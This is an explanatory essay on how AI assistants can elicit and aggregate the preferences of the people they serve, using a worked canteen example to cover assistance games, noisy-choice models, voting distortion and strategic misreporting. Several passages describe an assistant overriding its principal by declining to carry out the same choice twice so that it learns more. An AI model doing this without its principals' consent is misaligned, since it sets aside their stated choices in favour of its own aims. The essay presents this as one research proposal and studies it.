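# Eliciting comparisons among alternatives from the people an AI assistant serves

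## What a single choice reveals about a person's preferences

Preference elicitation means finding out how a person values a set of alternatives, usually so that somebody else can choose well on that person's behalf. Pollsters do it with ballots, and market researchers with surveys and purchase records. AI assistants have given the problem a new form, because software that books travel, steers a robot arm or orders food acts for people who have never written down what they want. The software can ask them, or it can infer their preferences from what they do. Observation requires no extra effort from people, but when someone picks one of several options, the choice shows only which one they like best and not how they would rank the rest.

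Dana, an office worker, has an AI system that orders her lunch. The canteen offers curry, soup, pasta, salad and fish. On Monday Dana chooses for herself and takes the curry. Dana is the *principal*, the person on whose behalf the system acts, and the system is the *assistant*. The five dishes are the *menu*. Dana's *utility* for a dish is a number, u(a), that measures how much she values dish a. Her *ranking* lists the dishes from best to worst, without showing how much more she values one than another. A *comparison* is a statement that she prefers one dish to another, or a choice interpreted as such a statement. Five dishes make ten pairs. Monday's choice settles the four pairs that include curry, but doesn't show which dish she prefers in any of the other six.

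*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that giving every dish a single number assumes Dana's preferences are complete, meaning that she has a view on every pair of dishes. She may have no view on pasta against salad, and in that case there is no full ranking to find. Most of the mathematics in this field does not account for that possibility.

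### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard model of an assistant that has to work out what its principal wants. Researchers now usually call this model the assistance game, and its two players are a human and a robot. The human knows the reward function, which fixes how good each outcome is, and the robot starts with only a probability distribution over possible reward functions. In each round both act, each sees what the other did, and both receive the same reward, computed from the human's function. The robot therefore does well only if the human does, and it gains by learning what the human values. This differs from copying the human's desires. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring that person coffee, not to want coffee itself.

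In the version of the assistance game in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the human observes their own current preference and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds, and then both collect the reward. Preferences may change from round to round. Each human action earns something directly and also signals what the human wants, but the most rewarding action may not be the most informative one. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) adds that the robot's belief about the human's goal matters to the human too, because the robot will act on it. A person who understands this may choose partly based on what the assistant will conclude.

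### Counting what a pick leaves out

Information theory measures the gap between a pick and a ranking in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Five dishes have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible rankings, so if the assistant starts with no idea which one is Dana's, learning it takes log2(120) = 6.9 bits. Her pick has only five possible outcomes, so it provides at most log2(5) = 2.3 bits, and less if the assistant half expected the curry. After Monday's pick, 24 rankings remain possible. A pick provides a smaller share of the ranking when there are more dishes, falling from a third of the bits with five dishes to about a seventh with ten (3.3 of 21.8).

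Watching Dana for longer does not help if she never makes a mistake and the menu never changes. When she takes the curry again on Tuesday, the assistant learns nothing new. Microsoft's *Unifying learning from preferences and demonstration via a ranking game* describes the same limit in robotics, where a robot often learns a task from *demonstrations*, which are actions an expert performs. Even an infinite number of demonstrations would show only which behaviour is best, not how the others rank. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a small example on a grid with two areas of high reward. Their simulated expert goes straight to the better area and stays there, so the robot learns where the maximum is "but little else".

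Changing the menu reveals more of Dana's ranking. If the curry sells out on Wednesday and she takes the soup, soup is her second choice. If curry and soup are both gone on Thursday, her pick that day is her third choice. With m options, m − 1 such choices give the whole ranking, because the last option needs no test. For Dana that means four choices, from menus of five, four, three and two dishes. Together they give 2.3 + 2 + 1.6 + 1 = 6.9 bits, the amount needed to specify a full ranking of five dishes.

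Learning the ranking is no quicker when Dana chooses without error. If soup ranks just above pasta, the assistant can learn that she prefers soup only by seeing her choose it when pasta is available, and she will do so only if everything she likes better than soup is missing from the menu. Each of the m − 1 neighbouring pairs therefore needs a separate choice from a menu without the better options. Two-dish menus would also work, but the assistant does not know in advance which dishes are neighbours. It would need at least seven two-way choices in the worst case, since each yields at most one bit and identifying the ranking takes 6.9 bits.

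The argument assumes that removing a dish doesn't change how the diner ranks the others. A diner who always orders the second-cheapest wine breaks that assumption, since removing the cheapest bottle changes which wine is second cheapest. The argument also assumes that someone can shrink the menu, because canteens rarely run out of dishes in the order it requires. An assistant that carries out its principal's choices can achieve much the same effect by declining to carry out the same choice twice, as *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) proposed.

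### Learning from errors

Real people do not take the curry every time. The queue is long, or they misread the board, or they hardly care. Most research on learning from choices describes this with one formula, in which the probability of picking option a is proportional to exp(β × u(a)):

P(a) = exp(β·u(a)) / [sum of exp(β·u(b)) over every option b on the menu]

The *rationality parameter*, β (beta), measures how reliably a person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows without limit they stop making errors. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many kinds of human feedback can be described by this formula. They also justified using it when all one knows is that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best, because it gives the distribution that assumes nothing further. A wider margin means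 a lower β. The formula is still commonly used, for instance in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026).

Suppose the menu has only curry, soup and fish, and Dana's utilities for them are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. With β = 5, the exponentials are exp(3) = 20.1, exp(2) = 7.4 and exp(0) = 1, which sum to 28.5. Dividing each by the sum gives the chance that Dana picks each dish, which is about 71% for curry, 26% for soup and 4% for fish (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding).

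The assistant can run this calculation backwards to infer Dana's ranking, and the gaps within it, from her repeated, imperfect choices from the same menu. She takes the curry 2.72 times as often as the soup. The natural logarithm of 2.72 is 1, and dividing by β gives a gap of 0.2 between the two utilities. She takes the soup 7.4 times as often as the fish, and the logarithm of 7.4 is 2, so the gap between those utilities is 0.4. The rates determine only the gaps, because adding the same amount to all three utilities would leave the rates unchanged. If the utilities sum to 1 by convention, they must be 0.6 for curry, 0.4 for soup and 0 for fish.

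If Dana becomes more reliable, this source dries up.

| β | Curry | Soup | Fish | Lunches per pick of the fish, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 3 |
| 1 | 42.2% | 34.6% | 23.2% | 4 |
| 5 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% | 28 |
| 20 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.0006% | 166,000 |

At β = 20, a Dana who prefers soup to fish and a Dana who prefers fish to soup both take the curry 98.2% of the time, so their choices differ only in the other 1.8% of lunches. As β goes to infinity, that difference disappears too, and as Jeon and colleagues note, each choice then shows only that the option picked is at least as good as every alternative. At the other extreme, β = 0, the picks have nothing to do with what Dana likes, so the useful range lies in between. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied how optimal their simulated robot expected its teacher to be. The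 robot did best at an intermediate setting, because many different reward functions predict the same behaviour from a perfect teacher.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) proved in *Human irrationality* that in some decisions between two actions, a perfectly rational person's behaviour carries no information about their reward function, while the behaviour of a person who follows the noisy formula identifies it completely. For example, if one action is always better by an unknown margin, a perfect chooser always takes it and the margin stays hidden, but a noisy chooser's error rate depends on the margin and so reveals it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, reached a similar result for comparisons between pairs of behaviours. Noisy answers reveal how much better one behaviour is than the other,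 while error-free answers reveal only which is better. According to the follow-up *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), two reward functions lead to the same noisy behaviour only if they differ in a few narrow ways, whereas a much wider class of changes leaves the best behaviour the same.

These results assume exact pick rates, which nobody has. At β = 5 Dana takes the fish about once in 28 lunches, so an assistant would need months of stable habits to estimate that rate even roughly. It would also need to know β, because the rates above fit β = 10 just as well, with utilities of about 0.47, 0.37 and 0.17. Assuming β = 10 when it is really 5 preserves the order of the utilities but halves the gaps between them. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes a robot that wrongly assumes its user gives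 reliable demonstrations and so infers the reward poorly. A robot that first learns β for each kind of feedback can ask for comparisons instead.

A more serious problem is that people's errors may not follow the formula at all. If Dana avoids the soup because its queue is always the longest, the assistant will conclude that she dislikes soup, and more data will only make it more certain. Chan and colleagues simulated people with systematic biases, such as looking only a few steps ahead. When a robot treated those biases as random noise, its inferences were so poor that it could do better by ignoring the behaviour and keeping its initial guess. The size of the effect in real people remains open, but the risk applies to any assistant that infers a ranking from people's mistakes.

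*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) attributes the formula's popularity partly to the fact that it satisfies Luce's axiom, named after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. This means that the ratio between two options' pick rates stays the same whatever else is on the menu. If the canteen drops the curry, Dana should still pick soup 7.4 times as often as fish, which is 88% of the time. An assistant can therefore predict what she will pick from menus it hasn't seen her use. Some of these predictions are odd, though. If the canteen adds a second, nearly identical curry, the formula predicts that Dana's soup rate will fall from 26% to 15%, but a real diner would more likely split her curry days between the two.

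### When the best action is enough

Often the assistant doesn't need all this. If it serves only Dana and the canteen offers the same dishes every day, it should order the curry however she feels about fish. Skalse and colleagues point out more generally that an assistant need not identify a unique reward function if every candidate that fits the data leads to the same action. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper with the same main title as the one on overriding, proves a version of this for an assistant that watches for a while and then commits to one action. The assistant's regret, the total utility lost compared with always taking the best action, is zero with a single error-free principal, but with several principals it in some cases keeps growing every round.

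Errors do little damage here. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies an assistant that sees which option a person asks for and then chooses which one to carry out. If the person asks for the best option more often than for any other, the assistant can carry out the most frequent request, and its expected total loss stays finite however long the arrangement lasts. For Dana at β = 5, the paper's bound on this loss is about 3.2 units of utility over a lifetime of lunches, which is equivalent to between five and six good curries.

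The same rule can fail when the person is still finding out what they like. Chan and colleagues consider someone who always asks for whatever has turned out best so far. If their first taste of the better dish happens to be bad, they may settle on the worse one. The assistant will then copy that choice, and neither will try the better dish again. The person's most frequent pick is now the worse dish, so counting more picks will not correct the mistake.

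If the curry runs out, an assistant that knows Dana's full ranking can always pick her second choice, whereas one that knows only her favourite has to guess among the four remaining dishes and will be right about one time in four.

Dana's choices are harder to predict from an unfamiliar menu. Her past lunches may not show whether she likes the curry because it is spicy or because it is served hot. If a new restaurant offers cold spicy noodles and a hot mild stew, the assistant has to decide which quality matters more to her. Skalse and colleagues proved a severe version of this problem, in which a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can assign any values at all to actions whose results differ in the new setting. The proof requires that rewards can vary with the state an action leads to, so it does not apply to simpler reward functions.

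Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a case in which a person and a robot have different options. The person can make two office items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while the robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If they consider only their own output, they make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. The robot, which started with no information about the person's preferences, infers that staples are better but can't tell that the difference is tiny. It makes 90 staples, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. In the optimal solution, the person makes one of each whenever they value a paperclip between about 0.45 and 0.55. In this example, that loses 0.02 on the person's own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. When a robot serves one person and shares their goal, the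 person therefore has good reason to choose a more informative action over the one that is best by itself, provided the robot understands why they chose it.

Some experimental evidence suggests that comparisons add what demonstrations lack. In work that Microsoft describes, simulated robots failed to learn to open a door or turn a pen in the hand from recordings of an expert alone, but succeeded once the researchers added a handful of the expert's rankings of other behaviours. Part of that gain probably came from easier exploration, since a robot can use the rankings to tell whether it is making progress long before it succeeds. The result therefore does not isolate the value of knowing a person's lower preferences.

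Even with a complete ranking, an assistant may not be able to tell which choice is best when it is unsure what its action will bring. Suppose the curry has sold out at the canteen, and a second counter serves either curry or fish with equal chance. If Dana's utilities are 0.6 for curry, 0.4 for soup and 0 for fish, she is better off with a certain soup, worth 0.4, than with the gamble, worth 0.3. If they were 0.8, 0.2 and 0, her ranking would be the same, but the gamble would be worth 0.4 and the soup only 0.2.

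## Why an assistant serving several people needs their rankings

Suppose the assistant starts ordering for Dana's colleague Omar as well, and the canteen delivers only one dish to their office each day. Dana's utilities are still 0.6 for curry, 0.4 for soup and 0 for fish. Omar's are 0 for curry, 0.4 for soup and 0.6 for fish. The *welfare* of a dish is the sum of everyone's utilities for it, so curry has a welfare of 0.6, soup 0.8 and fish 0.6. Soup is the best order for the pair, but neither would ever pick it. In the 2020 paper that proposed overriding repeated choices, Fickinger and colleagues use these numbers to show that an assistant with several principals needs to know more than their favourites.

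Taking turns would leave both Dana and Omar worse off than having soup every day. If the assistant alternates between curry and fish, each of them gets 0.3 a day on average, compared with 0.4 from soup.

### Why more watching does not help

An assistant that watches one error-free principal and then commits to one action incurs no regret, because she takes her best action and the assistant repeats it. With several principals, regret is measured in welfare and can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, as Fickinger and colleagues proved in their earlier 2020 paper.

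Dana and Omar are such a case. A lunch of curry or fish produces 0.2 units less welfare than the soup, so an assistant that commits to either dish loses 50 units over 250 working days. It also loses 0.2 units each day it watches them choose, because Dana and Omar each pick their own favourite.

Choosing the soup is a gamble, because Dana may care only about curry and Omar only about fish, with utilities of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) for curry, soup and fish. Their choices would look the same as before, but the soup would be worth nothing to either of them, while curry or fish would give a total utility of 1. Any fixed choice or random mixture loses welfare every day in at least one of the two cases, and the assistant cannot tell the cases apart by watching what Dana and Omar choose, however long it watches.

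A longer menu makes this worse. If pasta and salad are also available, any of three dishes could be the compromise, and the assistant can't tell which from the picks of curry and fish alone. The two rankings would show whether one dish is second on both lists.

### Measuring the loss

Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006), in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*, introduced a measure of how much welfare a decision rule can lose because it sees votes or rankings instead of utilities. They called it *distortion*:

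distortion of a rule = the largest possible value of (welfare of the best action) / (expected welfare of the action the rule selects)

A voting rule's distortion is the largest ratio of the best available welfare to the welfare the rule achieves, across every set of utilities that could have produced people's votes. A distortion of 1 means the rule always finds the best action, while a distortion of 10 means it can end up with a tenth of the available welfare.

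*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example with two options, a and b. Half of the n principals prefer a and half prefer b, so a rule that uses only their rankings has no basis for favouring either. Suppose it selects a. The principals who prefer a may hardly care, with utilities of about 1/2 for each option, while those who prefer b may have a utility of 1 for b and 0 for a. Total welfare is then about n/4 for a and 3n/4 for b, so the rule's choice yields about a third of the welfare that b would have.

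The example uses the usual convention that each person's utilities are non-negative and add up to 1. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal social choice functions*, adopt it so that everybody has the same weight. Without it, one person could have utilities so large that only their favourite mattered, and since a ranking doesn't show who that person is, even a lottery could do no better than order m, where m is the number of actions. ("Of order m" means within a constant factor of m once m is large.)

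The convention counts Omar and Dana equally even if Omar barely notices what he eats and Dana cares a great deal. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that adding up utilities assumes they can be compared between people, and that this assumption does not hold in every setting. It is probably acceptable for an assistant that orders lunch, but harder to accept where the principals have very different amounts at stake.

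### What favourites alone can guarantee

The simplest rule is plurality, which selects the action that the most people rank first. With n principals and m actions, the winner must be the favourite of at least n/m principals. Each of them values it at 1/m or more, because it is the largest of m values that add up to 1. The winner's welfare is therefore at least n/m². No action can have a welfare above n, so the distortion of plurality is at most m². With 100 actions, this bound guarantees only one ten-thousandth of the best welfare.

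The guarantee is better for small groups. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) gives the distortion of plurality as of order m times the smaller of n and m. The distortion cannot exceed n × m, because the winner has at least one supporter, who values it at 1/m or more, and the best welfare is at most n. For Dana, Omar and five dishes, it is at most 10.

Choosing an action uniformly at random does better than plurality in the worst case. With n principals and m actions, each principal's utilities add up to 1, so each has an expected utility of 1/m and the expected welfare is n/m. The best action has a welfare of at most n, so the distortion is at most m. With 100 actions, this improves the guarantee on distortion from 10,000 to 100, even though the rule uses no information from the principals.

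A lottery based on people's favourites could improve on this by at most a factor of two. Suppose that half of the m actions share the first-place votes equally and the other half get none. The lottery gives the m/2 actions without votes some total probability p, so at least one of them has a probability of at most 2p/m. Let that action be everybody's second choice, and let every principal split their utility equally between it and their favourite.

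The hidden second choice then has a welfare of n/2. Each action with votes has 2n/m supporters who value it at 1/2, so its welfare is n/m, and the remaining actions have zero welfare. The expected welfare is at most (2p/m) × (n/2) + (1 − p) × (n/m), which equals n/m for every p. The distortion is therefore at least m/2.

When the people an assistant serves choose without error from a full menu, the assistant learns only each person's favourite. With 100 actions, it cannot guarantee more than a fiftieth of the best possible welfare. *Distortion in Voting with Top-t Preferences* covers the cases between this and a full ranking, where each person ranks only their t favourites, and gives nearly exact bounds on what a voting rule can achieve.

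### What full rankings add

Boutilier and colleagues showed that a simple lottery over full rankings does better. Each principal gives every action a score of 1 divided by its rank, so the favourite gets 1, the second choice 1/2 and the third 1/3. These are called harmonic scores because their sum over m actions, H_m = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m, is a harmonic number. Half the time, the lottery draws an action uniformly at random. Otherwise, it draws one with probability proportional to its total score across principals.

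The distortion of this lottery is at most 2√(m·H_m). The proof needs two facts about the scores:

- A principal who ranks an action in place k values it at 1/k at most. The k − 1 actions above it are worth at least as much to her, so k times its utility cannot exceed her total of 1. Adding over all principals, an action's welfare is never more than its total score.
- Every principal gives out H_m points, so the scores of all the actions add up to n·H_m.

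Suppose the action with the highest welfare has a score of at least n√(H_m/m). On tails, the lottery selects it with probability at least n√(H_m/m) / (n·H_m) = 1/√(m·H_m). Tails comes up half the time, so even if every other action has zero welfare, the expected welfare is at least the highest welfare divided by 2√(m·H_m).

If instead the best action's score is below n√(H_m/m), its welfare is below that figure too. The heads draw alone contributes an expected welfare of n/(2m). Dividing n√(H_m/m) by n/(2m) gives 2√(m·H_m) again, so the bound holds in both cases. The coin toss combines the two draws because drawing by score favors an action that many people rank highly, and the uniform draw is good enough when no such action exists.

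With 100 actions, H_m is about 5.19 and the bound is 45.6. The uniform draw guarantees only a bound of 100, and no rule that uses only people's favourites can guarantee one below 50.

| Actions (m) | Plurality, at most | Uniform draw, at most | Any rule that sees only favourites, at least | Harmonic lottery, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 400 | 20 | 10 | 17.0 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 45.6 |
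| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 173 |

The advantage appears only on long menus. The harmonic bound falls below the uniform draw's at 13 actions, and from 80 actions it is better than any guarantee a rule could give from favourites alone. On Dana's five-dish menu its guarantee is worse than the uniform draw's, although the proof may understate how well the lottery does.

Fickinger and colleagues use the same scores in their overriding procedure and get a bound of the same order, √(m log m). The bound depends on the principals revealing their true rankings, which they may have reasons not to do.

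### How close this comes to the best possible

No lottery based only on rankings can guarantee a distortion below √m/3. To show this, Boutilier and colleagues divide the principals into √m equal groups, each with a different favourite. Any lottery must give at least one of these favourites a probability of 1/√m or less. Suppose the group that prefers it values no other action, while everybody else is indifferent among all m actions. That favourite then has a welfare of at least n/√m, while every other action has at most n/m, which gives the bound. With 100 actions the bound is 3.3, so a better lottery could in principle have a distortion well below 45.6.

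Boutilier and colleagues also designed a more intricate lottery whose distortion is very close to order √m. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, closed the remaining gap with a rule whose distortion is exactly of that order. Their rule relies on representative committees, which are small sets of actions chosen so that as many people as possible have a high-ranked option in the set. Fairness helps because a lottery does worst when it neglects the favourites of a large group who turn out to care strongly while everyone else is indifferent. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues also note that a lottery can be read as a way to divide something, such as time. Dana's assistant orders every day, so it could treat the probabilities as shares of the week's lunches.

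Rules that don't use chance gain almost nothing from full rankings. Caragiannis and co-authors proved in 2017 that, with m actions, every such rule has a distortion of at least order m², which plurality achieves using only people's favourites. Anshelevich and colleagues sketch the argument. In a simplified version, m − 1 actions share the first-place votes equally, and the remaining action, z, is second on everyone's list. If the rule selects z, people may care only about their favourites, in which case z is worth nothing. If the rule selects one of the favourites, its few supporters may be indifferent among all the actions, while everyone else splits their utility between their own favourite and z. With 100 actions, z is then worth about 4,900 times as much as the action selected.

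This example contains the same common second choice, z, that a rule using only favourites could not find. The full rankings reveal z but do not show whether anybody values it. A lottery can hedge by giving z some probability, whereas a deterministic rule must choose a single alternative.

### Worst cases and ordinary ones

Judging rules by their worst case can give strange results. The Borda count gives an action m − 1 points for each first place, m − 2 for each second place, and so on down to 0 for each last place, then selects the action with the highest total. Suppose Dana ranks all five dishes with curry first, soup second and fish last, and Omar ranks fish first, soup second and curry last. The soup gets 3 + 3 = 6 points, while curry and fish get 4 each. Most people would call soup a sensible compromise. But if Dana and Omar care only about their favourites, the soup is worth nothing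 to either of them, so the distortion of the Borda count has no upper limit.

*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) argues that results like this have limited the influence of distortion on the design of real voting systems. Judged by distortion, plurality is optimal among deterministic rules, even though it is notorious for letting similar candidates split the vote, and more respected methods perform very badly. The paper proposes a model in which people's votes are noisy, and finds that this conflict between distortion and the methods' reputations disappears.

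Boutilier and colleagues reach nearly the opposite verdict on Borda when they consider the average case instead of the worst case. Suppose each person's utility for each action is drawn independently from between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The action in place k of m then has an expected utility of (m + 1 − k)/(m + 1), which for five dishes means 5/6, 4/6, 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. These utilities fall in equal steps, as Borda scores do, so the Borda winner (the soup, for Dana and Omar) also has the highest expected welfare.

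Real tastes are not independent random numbers, so an assistant with many users could learn from samples of their utilities how much a second or third place is usually worth, and set the scores accordingly. Boutilier and colleagues tested this approach on simulated preferences and one real data set, and found very low expected distortion for both the Borda count and the fitted scores. *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues, 2023) later presented a rule with guarantees on expected distortion that hold for any distribution of utilities.

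The worst case also improves sharply when preferences have a known structure. Suppose the options are points in a space and each person is worse off in proportion to their distance from the chosen one, as when a group picks a place to meet. A deterministic rule can then guarantee a total distance of at most three times the minimum, however many options there are. Anshelevich and colleagues describe how researchers arrived at that bound over several years. No similar guarantee exists for choosing lunch, unless the dishes lie along some scale such as spiciness.

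I would therefore be wary of reading a distortion of 45 as a forecast.

The figure describes an outcome that is possible given the rankings, but an assistant that knows something about its users' tastes can usually expect to do much better.

### What a ranking leaves out

Suppose Dana's utilities were instead 0.9 for curry, 0.1 for soup and 0 for fish, and Omar's were 0 for curry, 0.1 for soup and 0.9 for fish. Both rankings would stay the same, but the total welfare from ordering soup would fall from 0.8 to 0.2, while curry and fish would each rise from 0.6 to 0.9. Soup would go from the best order to the worst, and an assistant that knew only the rankings could not tell which situation it was in.

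The assistant can still hedge by choosing with a lottery. In *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026) give a fast method for finding the lottery with the lowest distortion for any given set of rankings. They prove that the worst case for a lottery always occurs when each person splits their utility equally among their top few options and gives nothing to the rest. This is true because any utilities that fit a ranking are a weighted average of such equal splits. For example, Dana's original utilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 are one part "everything on curry" to four parts "half curry, half soup".

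Dana and Omar have three possible splits each, so there are nine combinations to check. The best lottery selects curry on three days in seven, fish on three and soup on one. It guarantees at least 4/7 of the best possible welfare, a distortion of 1.75. Ordering curry every day could yield only a quarter of the best possible welfare, and ordering soup every day has no guarantee. Ebadian, Latifian and their co-authors also computed exact worst cases for several well-known lotteries on short menus. The results were much better than the general formulas suggest, and they changed which rule performed best.

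A single question about intensity would help more than the hedge. The assistant could ask Dana to make the choice from the sold-out canteen, between soup for certain and an even chance of curry or fish. She would take the soup under her original utilities, but the gamble under the new ones, where the soup is worth 0.1 and the gamble 0.45. Omar would choose as she does in each case, so the assistant could tell from their answers which of the two situations it faced.

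Votes can also reflect how strongly people prefer each option if people vote at random, with probabilities that match those strengths. *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication* (Caragiannis and Procaccia, 2010) showed that this can make distortion very low, especially when there are many more voters than options. If Dana votes for curry 60% of the time and soup 40%, and Omar does the same with fish and soup, each dish's average number of votes equals its welfare, and soup wins in the long run. This method suits software agents better than people, who would sometimes have to vote against their favourite on purpose.

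Ordinary errors sometimes have the same effect. Under the noisy-choice formula with β = 1, soup makes up 34.6% of Dana's and Omar's combined picks, against 32.7% each for curry and fish, so an assistant that counted picks would choose soup. At β = 5, where errors are rarer, soup's share drops to 26% and the assistant would wrongly favor curry and fish.

### How many extra questions it takes

*Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) examines how far a few questions about how strongly people prefer their options can improve a rule that already has everyone's ranking. A value query asks how much an action is worth to a person, and a comparison query asks whether one action is worth at least a given number of times as much to them as another.

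One value query per person makes a large difference. The assistant asks each principal what their favourite action is worth to them, adds up the answers from the people who favour each action, and selects the action with the highest total, R. Nobody values any action above their favourite, so the best possible welfare is at most the sum of all the answers. That sum is at most m × R, because there are m actions and none has a total above R. The selected action's welfare is at least R, so the distortion is at most m without any lottery, compared with order m² for a deterministic rule that uses only rankings. The argument doesn't require each person's utilities to add up to 1.

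Asking about each person's top λ actions lowers the bound to 1 + (m − 1)/λ, where m is the number of actions. With 100 actions and ten questions (λ = 10), the bound is 10.9.

Amanatidis and colleagues ask fewer questions about long lists of actions by searching each person's ranking instead of working down from the top. The assistant looks for the lowest-ranked action worth at least a fixed fraction of the favourite's value. It asks how much the person values the action in the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the answer, and repeats, which takes about seven questions per person for 100 actions. It then gives every action ranked between the favourite and the action it found the same value as the action it found, and selects the action with the highest total value across everyone.

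With order log m questions, this method reaches a distortion of order √m, as good as the best lottery over rankings. Repeating the search for several fractions takes order log² m questions and reduces the distortion to a constant, regardless of menu size. Comparison queries can also achieve constant distortion if utilities add up to 1. The guarantees keep the same order if each answer is within a constant factor of the truth, which matters because few people could say precisely what a curry is worth to them.

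Asking each person to list the actions worth at least a certain amount to them may require even less information. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Matching* (2024) reports a result by Ebadian and others that one well-chosen threshold is enough for a distortion of order √m, where m is the number of actions. With 100 actions, each list contains at most 100 bits of information, against about 525 for a full ranking, and the guarantee is of the same order as with full rankings.

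Later work has put limits on how few questions could suffice. *Don't Roll the Dice, Ask Twice* (2022) proves that a deterministic rule with a fixed number λ of value queries per person has a distortion of at least order m^(1/λ), so two queries cannot beat order √m. In the related problem of giving each person a different item, two queries do achieve square-root distortion, and *Every Bit Helps*, by Ebadian and Shah, generalises that result. For a single shared choice, *Beyond the worst case* (2023) shows that constant distortion takes at least order log m queries per person. The number needed therefore lies between order log m and order log² m. For 100 actions, log² m is already about 44 (with logarithms to base 2), and asking for all 100 values would remove the distortion, so the reduction in questions matters mainly for much longer lists of actions.

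## Why people may misstate their preferences, and when acting honestly pays

Rankings and answers about intensity help an assistant only if they are true. While Dana was the only principal, she had no reason to mislead the assistant, because the more it knew about her, the better her lunches were. An assistant that orders one dish for several people tries to maximise the sum of their utilities, but each person cares about their own utility. Someone who understands how the assistant decides may get a better lunch by misreporting what they like.

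### Lies about the lower ranks

Suppose five people share the order. Dana and two colleagues rank curry first, soup second and fish last. The other two rank soup first, fish second and curry last. The assistant uses the Borda count, which here gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for last. If everyone is honest, soup beats curry by 7 points to 6.

| Reports | Curry | Soup | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|
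| Everyone is honest | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Curry's three supporters move soup to last place | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Soup's two supporters also move fish to first place | 6 | 2 | 7 |

When Dana and her two allies move soup to last place, curry wins. They still rank their true favourite first and lie only about soup and fish, so an assistant would not detect the lie by comparing their stated first choices with what they usually eat.

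Soup's supporters can respond by lying too. They prefer fish to curry, and if they rank fish first, it wins by 7 points to 6. All five people prefer soup to fish, so the two lies together leave everyone worse off than if they had all been honest.

If the assistant counted only first choices, curry would win by three votes to two and nobody could gain by lying. Curry's supporters would already have their favourite, and the other two people would be outvoted whichever dish they named. In this office, people can gain by lying only because the assistant also asks about their lower choices.

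One person can sometimes change the result by misstating their ranking. In a lecture example by Shah and Micha, two voters rank four options in the order b, a, c, d, and a third ranks them a, b, c, d. First place earns 3 points, second 2, third 1 and last 0, so b beats a by 8 points to 7. If the third voter moves b to last place, b drops to 6 points and a wins with 7. The lecture reports that when critics pointed this out to Jean-Charles de Borda, after whom the count is named, he replied that he intended his scheme only for honest men.

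Lies can also backfire when too many people tell them. Suppose two more people with Dana's ranking join the office, along with two who share Omar's (fish, soup, curry). If everyone reports honestly, soup gets 11 points, curry 10 and fish 6. If two or three of curry's five supporters put soup last, curry wins. If all five do, fish wins with 11 points, and those five get the dish they like least.

Slinko and White (2008), in *Is It Ever Safe to Vote Strategically?*, call this overshooting and prove that it offers only partial protection against lying. Under any rule that lets each of three or more options win and has no dictator, there are situations in which a voter can gain by lying and cannot lose, however many people with the same ranking tell the same lie. In the original office of five, for example, one liar produces a tie between curry and soup, and two or three make curry win.

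The same incentive may exist for people who help train language models by choosing the better of two answers. According to the textbook chapter *Aggregation*, direct preference optimisation, a common training method, favours answers with high Borda scores if the pairs come from the model's own distribution of answers. The chapter warns that annotators may answer strategically if they expect to benefit.

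### Gibbard's theorems

When only first choices are counted, a person can sometimes gain by misstating theirs. In *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, Conitzer and Walsh describe three voters choosing among a, b and c, with ties broken alphabetically. One voter names a and another names b. The third likes c best and a least. If the third voter honestly names c, the result is a three-way tie, which a wins. If the third voter names b instead, b wins, which that voter prefers to a.

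The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that no voting rule avoids the problem entirely. His *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) covers every procedure without an element of chance in which the outcome depends on what people do, whether they fill in ballots, make bids or steer a robot. A person has a dominant strategy if one action serves them at least as well as any other, whatever the others do. Gibbard showed that when three or more outcomes are possible, everyone is certain to have a dominant strategy only if there is a dictator, one person who can bring about any of the outcomes alone. The economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the version for voting.

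In the exceptions, no one gains by misreporting their preferences. A dictator gets whatever they ask for, so they have no reason to misstate what they want, and nobody else's report affects the outcome. When only two outcomes are possible and the majority decides, voting for the one you like less can only help that outcome win.

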